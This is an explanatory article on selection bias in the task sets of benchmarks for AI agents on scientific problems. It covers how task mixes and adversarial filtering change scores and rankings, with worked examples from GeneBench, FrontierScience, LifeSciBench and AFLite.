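# Selection bias in the task sets used to evaluate AI agents on scientific problems

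## What a benchmark of scientific tasks measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code, web search or a simulator. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, each of which has a collection of tasks, called the task set, and a rule for scoring the responses. Scientific benchmarks now exist for genetics, physics, chemistry, mathematics and machine-learning research. Their tasks range from answering an olympiad question in one line to replicating a whole published paper.

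People usually read a benchmark score to judge how an agent would do on problems outside the benchmark. If one agent solved a quarter of a set of genetics problems and another solved a tenth, a laboratory would want to know which would do better on its own problems, which are not in the set. The wider class of problems that a score is meant to represent is the target population. How useful the comparison is depends on whether the choice of tasks favoured one agent, and on whether a pass shows valid scientific reasoning (roughly, steps that really support the answer) or could have come from a shortcut.

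### One task, from draft to score

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) presents 103 data-analysis problems from genetics and quantitative biology and documents one of them in full. That problem uses a simulated health study of LDL cholesterol, a blood fat linked to heart disease, to which 520 people were invited. The agent must find which of 60 genetic variants has the strongest link with LDL, how much each copy of that variant raises it, and what the average LDL of all 520 people would be without medication. Three problems with the data make this difficult. Statins, the usual cholesterol drugs, have lowered the readings of treated people. Only 235 of those invited came for the blood test, and people with high cholesterol were far more likely to come. Two variants also have faulty genetic data that can make them appear to have the strongest link.

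The task follows a pattern of analysis that is common in the field, avoids textbook cases that a model might have memorised, and uses simulated data from which a careful analyst can recover one result: variant 42, a rise of 9.96 mg/dL per copy, and an average of 123.09 mg/dL. This result is the reference answer, the one treated as correct. Choosing it takes some care even with simulated data. The simulation used an effect of 10.8, but a sound analysis of the agent's files gives 9.96, so correct work would have been marked wrong under a key based on the hidden 10.8.

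As a check, Li and Ho then compared 15 versions of the analysis. The four sound versions came close enough to the reference answer to pass, and the eleven that left out or mishandled something important did not. Independent reviewers examined the science and considered whether the data support only one answer. The team also had current models try draft problems, then read the traces (records of each agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning) to look for leaks and unintended routes to the answer.

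Benchmark developers may also publish only some of the tasks they collect. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected over 500 olympiad-style questions and over 200 research questions in the natural sciences for *FrontierScience*, and published 100 and 60 of them, respectively. They keep the rest private as a held-out set to detect whether the published questions leak into training data. While writing the questions, they had also discarded or reworked those that OpenAI's internal models got right. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) built about 100 machine-learning research tasks for *AIRS-Bench* and kept 20 to make the benchmark tractable and accurate.

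An agent that attempts the LDL problem receives a short prompt, three data files and a closed computing environment with the usual Python libraries and no internet. The prompt names the quantities to estimate and gives no hint of the method. The harness is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and organises its attempts. A benchmark scores the whole system, which consists of the model, the harness and their settings. Lupidi and colleagues, however, reserve the word "agent" for a model together with its search procedure. Settings and harness can both change the score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1.9% on GeneBench with its reasoning switched off and 25.0% at the highest reasoning setting. In AIRS-Bench, GPT-4o did better with a harness that explores a tree of solutions than with one that works in a single line, while another model, CWM, did better with the single-line harness.

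The grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether a response passes. For the LDL problem, it is a Python script. To pass, a run must match the variant exactly, give an effect within 0.40 mg/dL of the reference answer and give an average within 1.00. The agent also writes a short account of its method, which does not affect the grade.

GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, passed the LDL problem in 42.4% of its runs. Li and Ho compute this rate for each of the 103 problems and average the rates with equal weight, which gives the 25.0%. An average score over k attempts is called mean@k. The other common figure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and it can be far higher. At a pass rate of 42.4%, five independent tries at the LDL problem would produce at least one success about 94% of the time. Over the whole task set, GPT-5.5 solved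 58.3% of the problems at least once in 39 to 60 runs per problem, more than double its mean. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k where a single success is enough. That makes it suitable for a search for a proof that a computer can check, but poorly suited to an analysis that a scientist will run once and believe.

### From the task set to the target population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A claim about the target population of tasks requires generalized accuracy, and the published score can differ from it for several reasons.

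Selection bias is a systematic gap between performance on the task set and performance on the target population, caused by how the authors chose the tasks. The LDL problem contains the same fault. An analyst who corrects for the statins but averages only over the people who came for the blood test gets 129.65 mg/dL instead of 123.09, because the people who came tended to have higher cholesterol. In a benchmark, the corresponding link is between whether a task is chosen and whether it is solved, and a covariance formula converts the strength of that link into the size of the gap.

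Contestants sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore cannot predict how well a model handles larger numbers, as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, in science and other fields, and found that only 17.1% chose even part of their items at random. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were conveniently available. Sometimes the restriction is deliberate and sensible. The 25 tasks in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) passed a four-stage filter that kept only work on which an agent can improve its result step by step, and the paper stresses that the rejected candidates were typically sound. Because of this filter, the scores measure performance on research of that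 kind and little else.

Selection bias doesn't change a ranking if it shifts every system's score by the same amount. Suppose two systems each solve 60% of all chemistry problems, and a benchmark leaves out every problem whose solution is longer than a page. If both now score 70%, the benchmark overstates their ability but still correctly shows them as tied. Differential bias, which is selection bias that is larger for one system than for another, does change the comparison. Suppose half of the chemistry problems are calculations and half ask for a reaction mechanism. System A solves 80% of the calculations and 40% of the mechanism problems, while System B solves 60% of each. Both solve 60% of all the problems, but on a benchmark of 80 calculations and 20 mechanism problems, A scores 72% and B scores 60%.

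FrontierScience is probably biased against OpenAI's models relative to others, as its authors expect, because they discarded questions that those models had solved. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes fixed rules, whose outcome depends on no model, from filters that use model outputs, where the surviving tasks depend on which models took part. Fixed rules can still remove a large share of a benchmark. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks outside the natural sciences and found that seven excluded between a fifth and nearly all of their units, and that five had restrictions their documentation did not fully describe.

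Sampling error is easy to confuse with selection bias because both come from testing on some problems and not others, but sampling error is due to chance. If the chemists pick 50 problems at random, A may solve 34 and B 28 even though the two are equally good, and B may do better on the next 50. Adding problems reduces sampling error but not selection bias. With five thousand problems in the same four-to-one mix, A would still score about 72%, and the larger sample would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, once the error bars accounted for the random draw of questions. Those error bars don't account for bias in how the questions were selected.

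Even a weak correlation between selection and score can bias a benchmark's average. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled responses people had scored for satisfaction, picking responses that users had rejected about twice as often as it picked the others. The correlation between being picked and the score was only 0.029, yet the resulting bias in the average matched that of a typical opt-in online survey. Evaluators cannot detect such a bias, or confirm that a correction has removed it, from the sampled scores alone, so they also need to know how the responses were selected.

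Contamination is a system's exposure to a task or its answer, either in training or by searching during the test. If ten of the fifty chemistry problems appear with solutions in lecture notes that went into B's training data, B can gain points by recalling them, however well the chemists drew their sample. A reference answer can also be wrong. If one answer is missing a factor of two, every system that solves the problem correctly fails it, and a system that makes the same mistake passes. Both faults can favour one system over another, as selection can, but a better mix of tasks does not correct them.

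### Task formats and who can grade them

Closed questions with one answer are the easiest to grade. A biology question in the olympiad part of FrontierScience describes cells under two drug treatments and the RNA seen on a gel, and asks what drives the change in how the cells splice a gene. The answer is the elongation rate of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A program can compare numbers or match strings, though Wang and colleagues used a model, GPT-5, to check whether answers were equivalent. The format also skews their olympiad set towards physics and chemistry, because it is harder to write biology questions that end in a checkable number or expression.

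A program can also grade data analysis if only one answer is defensible. Li and Ho ensured this by simulating their data. In *BixBench3* (2026), agents instead repeat analyses from published biology studies, and a program compares their output files with the original ones. The prompt must prescribe the method, because a valid alternative would produce different files and a low score. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can carry out an analysis but not whether it can choose one. The answer key also contains any mistakes the original authors made.

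Replication tasks require an agent to reproduce a paper's results. *PRBench* (2026) does this for computational physics. The best system scored only 34%, and the agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to reproduce the data. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), replication benchmarks reduce the question of whether an agent did science to one of three checks: whether the code runs, whether the output matches, or whether the work satisfies a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. A program can do the first two checks, but scoring against a rubric usually requires a model or an expert. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) combines these approaches. The evaluators rerun the agent's work in a clean environment, rather than relying on its final report alone, and freeze the outputs. A model then scores the parts that need scientific interpretation against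 a hidden rubric.

Whether a proof can be graded mechanically depends on the language it is written in. A proof in ordinary prose can contain a subtle error that both human and model graders miss. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), the agent writes in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Lean only certifies a proof of the formal statement that somebody supplied, and *Turing Agent* (2026) makes clear that whether this statement matches the original claim needs a separate check. Using Lean can also narrow the range of mathematics tested. For the Lean problems in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a human reviewer keeps only theorems whose proofs can reasonably be formalised, because models otherwise score near zero. The result therefore covers only mathematics that is reasonably practical to formalise in Lean.

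Open-ended research has no single answer to match, so in the research part of FrontierScience, GPT-5 grades each response on a ten-point rubric, with seven points needed to pass. In a plasma-physics problem, for example, one point is for the correct general formula for the wave frequencies and another is for simplifying it correctly for a cold plasma. The best score on the research part was 25%, compared with 77% on the olympiad questions, but the two parts differ in grading method as well as difficulty, since an olympiad response only has to match the reference answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses 15 open problems that have no reference solution. A grading agent applies two rubrics, one for the requirements of the particular problem and one for the integrity of the work.

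The choice of grader therefore affects which tasks get written. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of official evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading pulls benchmarks towards abilities that a machine can readily score. It advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. This would reveal a bad grader but not the imbalance in the chemistry benchmark, whose authors may have settled on 80 calculations simply because a script can mark them.

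## How the mix of tasks changes which system ranks first

On the chemistry benchmark with 80 calculations and 20 mechanism problems, System A scored twelve points higher than an equally good rival. A short formula gives the size of this distortion for any mix of tasks and any pair of systems.

### The covariance formula

Let P be the mix of tasks in the target population, Q the mix in the task set, and w = Q/P the ratio between them for each kind of task. A kind of task that is twice as common in the benchmark as in the population has w = 2, and one that the benchmark leaves out has w = 0. Let s be a system's score on a task. Averaging s over the benchmark gives the same result as averaging w × s over the population, because w scales each kind of task to its share of the benchmark. The average of w over the population is 1, so subtracting the system's true average leaves a covariance:

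E_Q[s] − E_P[s] = E_P[w·s] − E_P[w]·E_P[s] = Cov_P(w, s)

A benchmark score overstates a system's ability to the extent that it over-represents tasks the system is good at. The error in A's lead over B is Cov_P(w, s_A − s_B), which depends on whether the over-represented tasks are the ones where A has its largest advantage. The error is zero if A's advantage is the same on every kind of task.

The formula assumes that every task in the benchmark belongs to the target population. A puzzle that no scientist would face has P = 0, which leaves w undefined, and including it adds an error that the covariance doesn't capture.

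Suppose a laboratory's work is half computational tasks and half experimental reasoning, such as choosing controls or explaining why an assay failed. Suppose also that a benchmark's tasks are 80% computational and 20% experimental.

| | Computational | Experimental | Even mix | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| System B | 60% | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| A's lead (points) | +20 | −20 | 0 | +12 |
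| w | 1.6 | 0.4 | | |

The covariance of w with A's score is 15 points and with B's score is 3 points, so the benchmark overstates A by 15 points and B by 3. The difference of 12 points is A's false lead. The same figure can be calculated as the correlation between w and A's lead multiplied by their two spreads. The correlation is 1, w departs from its average by 0.6, and A's lead departs from its average by 20 points, which gives 12 points. The distortion would be smaller if the mix of tasks were more even or the two systems' strengths were more alike.

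If c is the share of benchmark tasks that are computational, A's lead over B is 40c − 20 points. At c = 0.2, B leads 52 to 40. But if A were better at both kinds of task, B could not lead at any value of c.

### Why task sets are lopsided

Ease of grading is one cause of an uneven mix of tasks. It skewed FrontierScience's olympiad questions towards physics and chemistry. It probably shapes many other task sets too, since 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching.

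Contributors also write about what they know. For *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues recruited 173 scientists with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The benchmark covers drug discovery in depth, but none of its seven biological domains is ecology. The team also excluded or restricted material that could create biological safety risks, a sensible rule that removes some kinds of biology more than others.

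A benchmark that reuses existing data also keeps the earlier choices about what to include. In the same review, 42.6% of benchmarks took data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.

Some designers prefer tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot distinguish between them. If p is the chance of solving a task, the information a pass or fail gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes testing new agents only on tasks with past pass rates of 30–70%, which removes 44–70% of the tasks. This rule can also change the subject matter. SciCode, a set of research programming problems, has only four of its 65 tasks in that range, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results.

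Suites built from published research also favour work with public code and modest computing needs. *Automating ML for Science* started with 497 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. A Claude model kept the 207 on scientific subjects and scored them against seven criteria, which 70 appeared to meet. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of those and admitted 10 after inspecting the papers and code. The criteria included open code and data and a published result with room for improvement. The computing limit was the hardest to meet, as only 43% of the 207 papers had a baseline model that could train within six hours on one data-centre GPU.

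Choosing tasks with short training jobs might favour one agent over another. In the 12 hours allowed for each run, Claude Opus kept launching experiments and adjusting to the results, while OpenAI's Codex tended to commit early to one long script and wait. Opus improved the published results by 10.4% on average and Codex by 4.4%. Short training jobs leave more time for repeated experiments, so the gap could be smaller on research where a single experiment takes a week.

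Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, relied more on judgement. They searched the literature across several sciences and classified 255 of the 550 papers they found as candidates for tasks in which an agent must operate a specialist scientific model. After checking that the specialist models' weights and code were available, they chose two tasks from astrophysics and two from genomics, each testing a different step of the work. In three of the tasks, the specialist model is better than the general model that drives the agent. The fourth is a set of astronomy questions. The general model alone scores 96.7% on them and the specialist scores 67.1%, so the agent should ignore the specialist. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored 68.5% on average.

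Hand-picking helped here, because a random draw of four tasks could easily have missed this failure. But the three-to-one ratio of tasks does not estimate how often scientists meet each situation, and an average over the four would weight the situations by that ratio. The staged filter in *Automating ML for Science* lets a critic see how many candidates each rule removed and work out what is missing. This holds for only half of that suite, because the team chose the other ten benchmarks from other venues.

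### The benchmark lottery

Concern about the choice of tasks is older than scientific agents. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method needs luck as well as merit, because it must suit the tasks its field happens to have adopted. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and ranked the models again on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. These rankings produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 disagreed on the top three places.

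Many of the 55 models were variations on one architecture, so small changes could easily reorder them. The experiment shows that the choice of tasks could determine which model ranked first, but not which of the six should have ranked first, since that depends on the target population of tasks.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger analysis of more recent models. It examines the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Weighting the six benchmarks at random changed the top-ranked model 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark. Two of the other benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the equal-weight average counted nearly the same ability twice.

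Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark authors choose their tasks. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine-learning and language conferences, and 29 experts assessed the 445 benchmarks that qualified. Another 27.0% of the benchmarks relied partly on conveniently available data, in addition to those that relied on it entirely. Some targeted sampling, in which authors define a space of tasks and pick from it, was used in 55.2%, and 46.2% selected some items by fixed criteria. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. These percentages are approximate, because the experts agreed only moderately on 46 papers that they assessed twice (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review's coverage also ends before most of the scientific agent benchmarks of 2026 appeared.

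Targeted sampling can be better than a random draw from a poor source, as the astronomy task showed. But it lets the authors choose the proportions of tasks, which matters more when they also build one of the systems being tested.

### What a developer's own benchmark can show

OpenAI published LifeSciBench in June 2026. It has 750 free-response tasks, each with a rubric, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's own life-science model, came first with a pass rate of 36.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 25.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 23.6%. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.3, ranked lower. The list included no model from Anthropic.

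Of 453 outside experts, 98.3% agreed that the tasks they reviewed reflected realistic work. But a benchmark made up entirely of realistic tasks can still have them in the wrong proportions. Liu and colleagues took their seven categories of work from a survey of practising scientists, and one of these, scientific communication, has nine of the 750 tasks.

Changing the proportions of task types could double GPT-Rosalind's overall pass rate without any change in the model. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives its pass rate as 30.3% on data analysis, 57.7% on translation (connecting laboratory evidence to clinical use) and 71.1% on those nine communication tasks.

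GPT-Rosalind's ranking above GPT-5.5 is more robust, because no weighting of text-only tasks and tasks with attached files or links would reverse it. GPT-Rosalind leads by 45.1% to 29.9% on the text-only tasks and by 28.1% to 21.9% on those with files or links. About 53% of the tasks have files or links, and weighting the two leads accordingly gives the overall lead of 10.4 points. In a laboratory where every task involves files, the lead would be 6.2 points.

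A different mix of tasks could easily reverse the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. With partial credit they score 0.519 and 0.515, but Gemini alone had the best score on 214 tasks. Liu and colleagues found that these wins came more often on some difficult tasks with exact outputs, such as biological sequences. A benchmark with more of those tasks would probably move Gemini ahead of GPT-5.5 into second place.

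OpenAI designed LifeSciBench to "measure and continuously improve" GPT-Rosalind's real-world impact, according to the company's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. A developer that uses a benchmark to guide improvements will tend to improve its model most on the benchmark's most common kinds of task. The covariance between w and the model's advantage then grows, even if no test question ever enters the training data. GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 was 10.4 points on LifeSciBench, 7.4 on a test of laboratory protocols, 2.4 on medicinal chemistry and 1.2 on GeneBench. This pattern is only suggestive evidence of such an effect, because the four benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring.

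LifeSciBench is therefore good evidence of where OpenAI's models have improved and where they still fail, but weaker evidence that GPT-Rosalind beats other developers' models at life science in general. Supporting that claim would require someone with no model in the comparison to supply the tasks, or at least to set the share of each type.

### Does "science" have a target population?

One objection to the formula is that it requires P, which nobody knows for science. There is no register of scientific problems to sample from. Problems could be weighted equally, by the hours people spend on them, or by what a solution would be worth, and each choice gives a different P and a different bias.

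The objection is right for science as a whole, but it applies to the rankings as much as to criticism of them. Every benchmark average has weights, usually the same for every task, and anyone who reads the average as a measure of scientific ability has accepted those weights as P. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method behind a public index of models, represents science by two benchmarks, the hard subset of CritPt v2 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. That is also a choice of P, and it is hard to defend as a description of science.

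Narrower populations are easier to define. For example, a laboratory can list the problems its analysts worked on last year. For work in general, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with employment data. The benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Weighting tasks by employment may be wrong for some purposes, but the weights are explicit, so a critic can propose others. Benchmark authors can also limit their claims. Wiedmann and colleagues state that their selection covers the demands of operating a specialist model, "not science as a whole".

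A rough estimate of P is often enough to choose between systems. In the two-domain example, A leads whenever computational tasks make up more than half of the work. A laboratory that estimates its own share at between 70% and 90% can choose A without knowing the exact figure.

To apply this reasoning, the laboratory needs a separate score for each kind of task. It can then multiply each score by that task's share of its own work and add the results. With equal shares, A and B again score 55% each. Reweighting adds noise because it gives more weight to the kind of task with the fewest examples. With 80 computational and 20 experimental tasks, the standard error of A's reweighted score is about 5.6 points, compared with 4.3 if there were 50 of each. Nine communication tasks are too few to be given much weight. Reweighting also cannot make up for a missing kind of task or correct a skew within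 a category, such as computational tasks that all come from genomics.

Questions can also be reweighted so that a benchmark reproduces a chosen ranking of models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns these weights. In one test, the target was a ranking on physics questions, and the only related material available was a set of geometry problems. The most heavily weighted questions included many more from an unrelated test of following instructions than from the geometry set. Such weights may predict which existing model is better at physics, but they are not much of a guide to the content of physics, and they could be misleading for a new model with an unusual pattern of strengths.

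### Trusting rankings more than scores

Rankings may be safer than scores when the right task weights are uncertain, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. His best evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built to match the size of ImageNet, the standard benchmark in image recognition, but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They filled it with noisy data from the web and trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

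The covariance formula suggests why rankings can be this stable. If the better model is better on nearly every kind of task, s_A − s_B stays positive, and changing the mix of tasks affects the size of the lead but not which model leads.

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. The ImageNot experiment controlled the training data, but nobody outside the lab that built a language model knows what it was trained on, and a worse model may rank higher because its training suited the test better. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, which outsiders can do more easily with open models than with closed ones. Benchmarks for language models also combine many tasks, and he points out that a combined ranking becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse. Adding weak models to some popular multi-task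 benchmarks can change the order of the top models. *Quanta Magazine*, in its October 2026 interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, reports that he sees current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

Sha and Zhao offer a way to test whether a benchmark's ranking depends on its mix of tasks. They take the table of which models passed which tasks, subtract each task's average pass rate, and break what remains into independent patterns of variation with strengths σ₁, σ₂, …. The effective number of patterns is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴. It equals 1 if every task ranks the models the same way, and K if K patterns are equally strong. For the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that includes biology, chemistry and economics, it is 1.1, so the mix of subjects hardly affects the ranking.

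The correlation between scores on two tests depends on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, have a correlation of about +0.5, because larger models tend to do better on both. Within a selected group of 188 models, the correlation is −0.64. Rankings can therefore look stable across a wide range of models even when the order of those competing for first place depends on the mix of tasks. In the selected group, an equal-weight average of the two standardised scores has a correlation of only √((1 − 0.64)/2), or 0.42, with each score, and no other positive weights give a higher correlation with both.

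Evidence that agent rankings are stable is encouraging but limited. Ndzomga tested small subsets of tasks from eight benchmarks and found that the best selection methods produced rankings that correlated at 0.90–0.96 with those from the full benchmarks, even for new agents and unfamiliar harnesses. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. But the study judged subsets by how well they matched the full benchmark, so if a benchmark gives too much weight to some kinds of task, a subset that matches it will have the same bias.

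The ranking also depends on how results are combined across tasks. In *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus had the highest mean improvement, 10.4%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Sonnet, but Sonnet was the best agent on nine of the 20 benchmarks and Opus on six. Two benchmarks, one on electrical power flow and one on images of Mars, accounted for more than half of Opus's total improvement, and its average over the other 18 was about 5.4%. The team does not use these averages as a leaderboard because repeated runs of the same agent vary too much.

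One direct way to check whether a ranking depends on the mix of tasks is to remove part of the benchmark and rank the systems again. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital tokens, is an example from outside science. Its top three models kept their places under three different weightings. When the evaluators then left out each of 41 groups of related tasks in turn, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always took the first two places, but removing one of the groups put Opus first. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these two models lead the rest than that Sol is better than Opus.

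Removing tasks can also reorder systems with similar scores by chance. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a control for this. The method rebuilds a benchmark around questions that show little bias towards any family of models, while preserving the balance of question groups and difficulty. It compares the new ranking with rankings from matched random subsets. A change in ranking is evidence that the mix of tasks matters only if it exceeds the changes produced by the random subsets.

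## Removing the tasks that a chosen model can solve

Benchmark authors can also run candidate tasks on one or more models and build the benchmark from the tasks the models get wrong. This is called adversarial filtering (Bowman and Dahl, 2021, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*). Some authors rewrite a solved task until the model fails it, instead of dropping it. A model used in either way is a filter model.

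Authors filter out tasks that models can already solve because a test becomes less useful as models improve. When GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by PhD experts, came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). Improvements are hard to detect near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same fraction of the remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as much data, according to Bowman and Dahl. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that if most questions are easy, two models that do equally well on the easy questions will look nearly tied, even if they perform very differently on the hard ones.

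*AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can formalise textbook mathematics in Lean. All nine models tested solved the same 129 of its 341 tasks, and none solved another 59, so more than half of the tasks did not distinguish between the models. Dropping the 129 would not change any model's lead in the number of tasks solved, and it would leave more money for harder tasks. Dropping tasks that only some models can solve is a problem because it can change those leads.

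### How a filter separates two equal systems

Suppose that Systems A and B each solve 400 of 1,000 candidate tasks, and that 250 of those tasks are solved by both. Using A as the filter model removes the 400 tasks it solved. B solved 150 of the remaining 600, so it scores 25% and A scores 0%, although both solved 40% of the original candidates. Even if B were the weaker system and had solved only 300 candidates, 200 of them also solved by A, it would still lead by 17% to 0%.

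B's score depends on how closely its successes match A's. Let m be the share of candidates that each system solves, and ρ the correlation between their task-by-task results. The tasks that B solves and A fails then make up a share m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) of all the candidates. The tasks that A fails make up a share 1 − m, so B's score on the filtered benchmark is

m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) / (1 − m) = m(1 − ρ)

In the example, m is 0.4 and ρ is 0.375, which gives 25%. If the two systems' results were unrelated, B would still score 40%, and if they were identical, both would score zero. Among equally able systems, the one that least resembles the filter model therefore ranks first on the filtered benchmark. Bowman and Dahl warned that this rewards models that are "different without being better". A developer could raise a system's score by avoiding the filter model's training data.

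A would score zero if it repeated its results exactly, but models usually run with some randomness. Suppose instead that A's 400 successes came from 800 tasks that it solves half the time, and that it never solves the other 200. Removing the 400 solved tasks leaves those 200 and another 400 that A failed by chance. On a retest, A solves half of the 400 and scores 200 out of 600, or 33%. The formula gives the same answer when the correlation between A's two runs is set to its value here, 1/6.

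This is regression to the mean. When people select tasks for an extreme result that was partly luck, a second measurement tends to be less extreme. A's score rises from 0% to 33% although A has not changed, and anyone who compared the retest with the screening would mistake the increase for progress. *Phantom Gains* (2026) avoids this mistake by selecting problems that a model had solved in 25–75% of eight attempts, measuring them again with 128 attempts, and using only the second measurement as the baseline for later changes.

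Luck also makes the filter less unfair, because only a consistent difference between the two systems produces a lasting handicap. If chance alone decided which of the 800 tasks A solved, B's successes among them would split about evenly between the dropped tasks and the kept ones. If all 400 of B's successes came from those 800, B would also score 33%.

Giving the filter model more attempts reduces the role of luck and makes the filter stricter. If A had four attempts at each task and the authors dropped every task it solved even once, about 250 tasks would remain and A would score 10% on a retest. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a problem set, Apex, that uses this kind of rule. Its builders ran four leading models four times each on hard problems from 2025 high-school mathematics competitions and kept the 12 problems that no model solved in any attempt. They put another 48, which some model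 had failed at least once, into a separate shortlist. Such a strict rule leaves a very small test, in which each problem is worth more than eight percentage points.

### Newer models from the same family

Successors to a filter model may fail many of the same tasks, because developers build new models with the data and methods of earlier ones, and sometimes with their weights. The filtering may therefore still lower some models' scores when the benchmark is in wide use, even though the filter model itself is often out of date by then.

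*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this kind of resemblance in 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' question-by-question results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. With those correlations, the formula implies that a model that solves 40% of the candidates would score 13% after filtering if it is from the filter model's family and 19% if it is from another.

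The evidence from language models is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer added about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. This shows that related models make similar mistakes, but a filter depends on which questions they fail, not on which wrong answers they pick. By contrast, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs.

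Models from different developers seem to be growing more alike in their errors, which would spread the handicap more evenly. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies and architectures, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. On AutoformBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, and all nine models, including Astra, solved 282 between them. Removing the tasks Astra solved would leave 60, only one of which any other model had solved. This filter would handicap the other models almost as much as Astra, but the remaining tasks would barely distinguish between them.

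### The AFLite experiments

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran the experiment that began research on this problem. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. An example counts as easy if simple classifiers can predict its label from a filter model's internal representation of it. AFLite first partly trains the filter model on the task and records its representation of each example. It then trains many simple classifiers on these representations, each using a random part of the training data, and has them predict the labels of the evaluation examples. It drops any evaluation example that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until a round removes few training examples.

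Phang and colleagues used 18 models to filter four datasets. Two of the datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then scored fully trained versions of all 18 models on each filtered set. Filtering made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered version of MNLI, one of the sentence datasets. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

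The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter model, most of all when strong models filtered the sentence datasets. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the surviving examples may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and small random differences reorder them. The second explanation fits the scores on the sentence datasets, which were within about ten points of each other. But noise cannot explain why a model scored on a set filtered with its own base model usually fell several places among the 18 and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

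The filter also tended to keep examples that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and the labellers agreed less about the remaining examples when the filter model was stronger. Some of these examples are probably ambiguous or mislabelled, since a filter also keeps questions with a wrong answer key.

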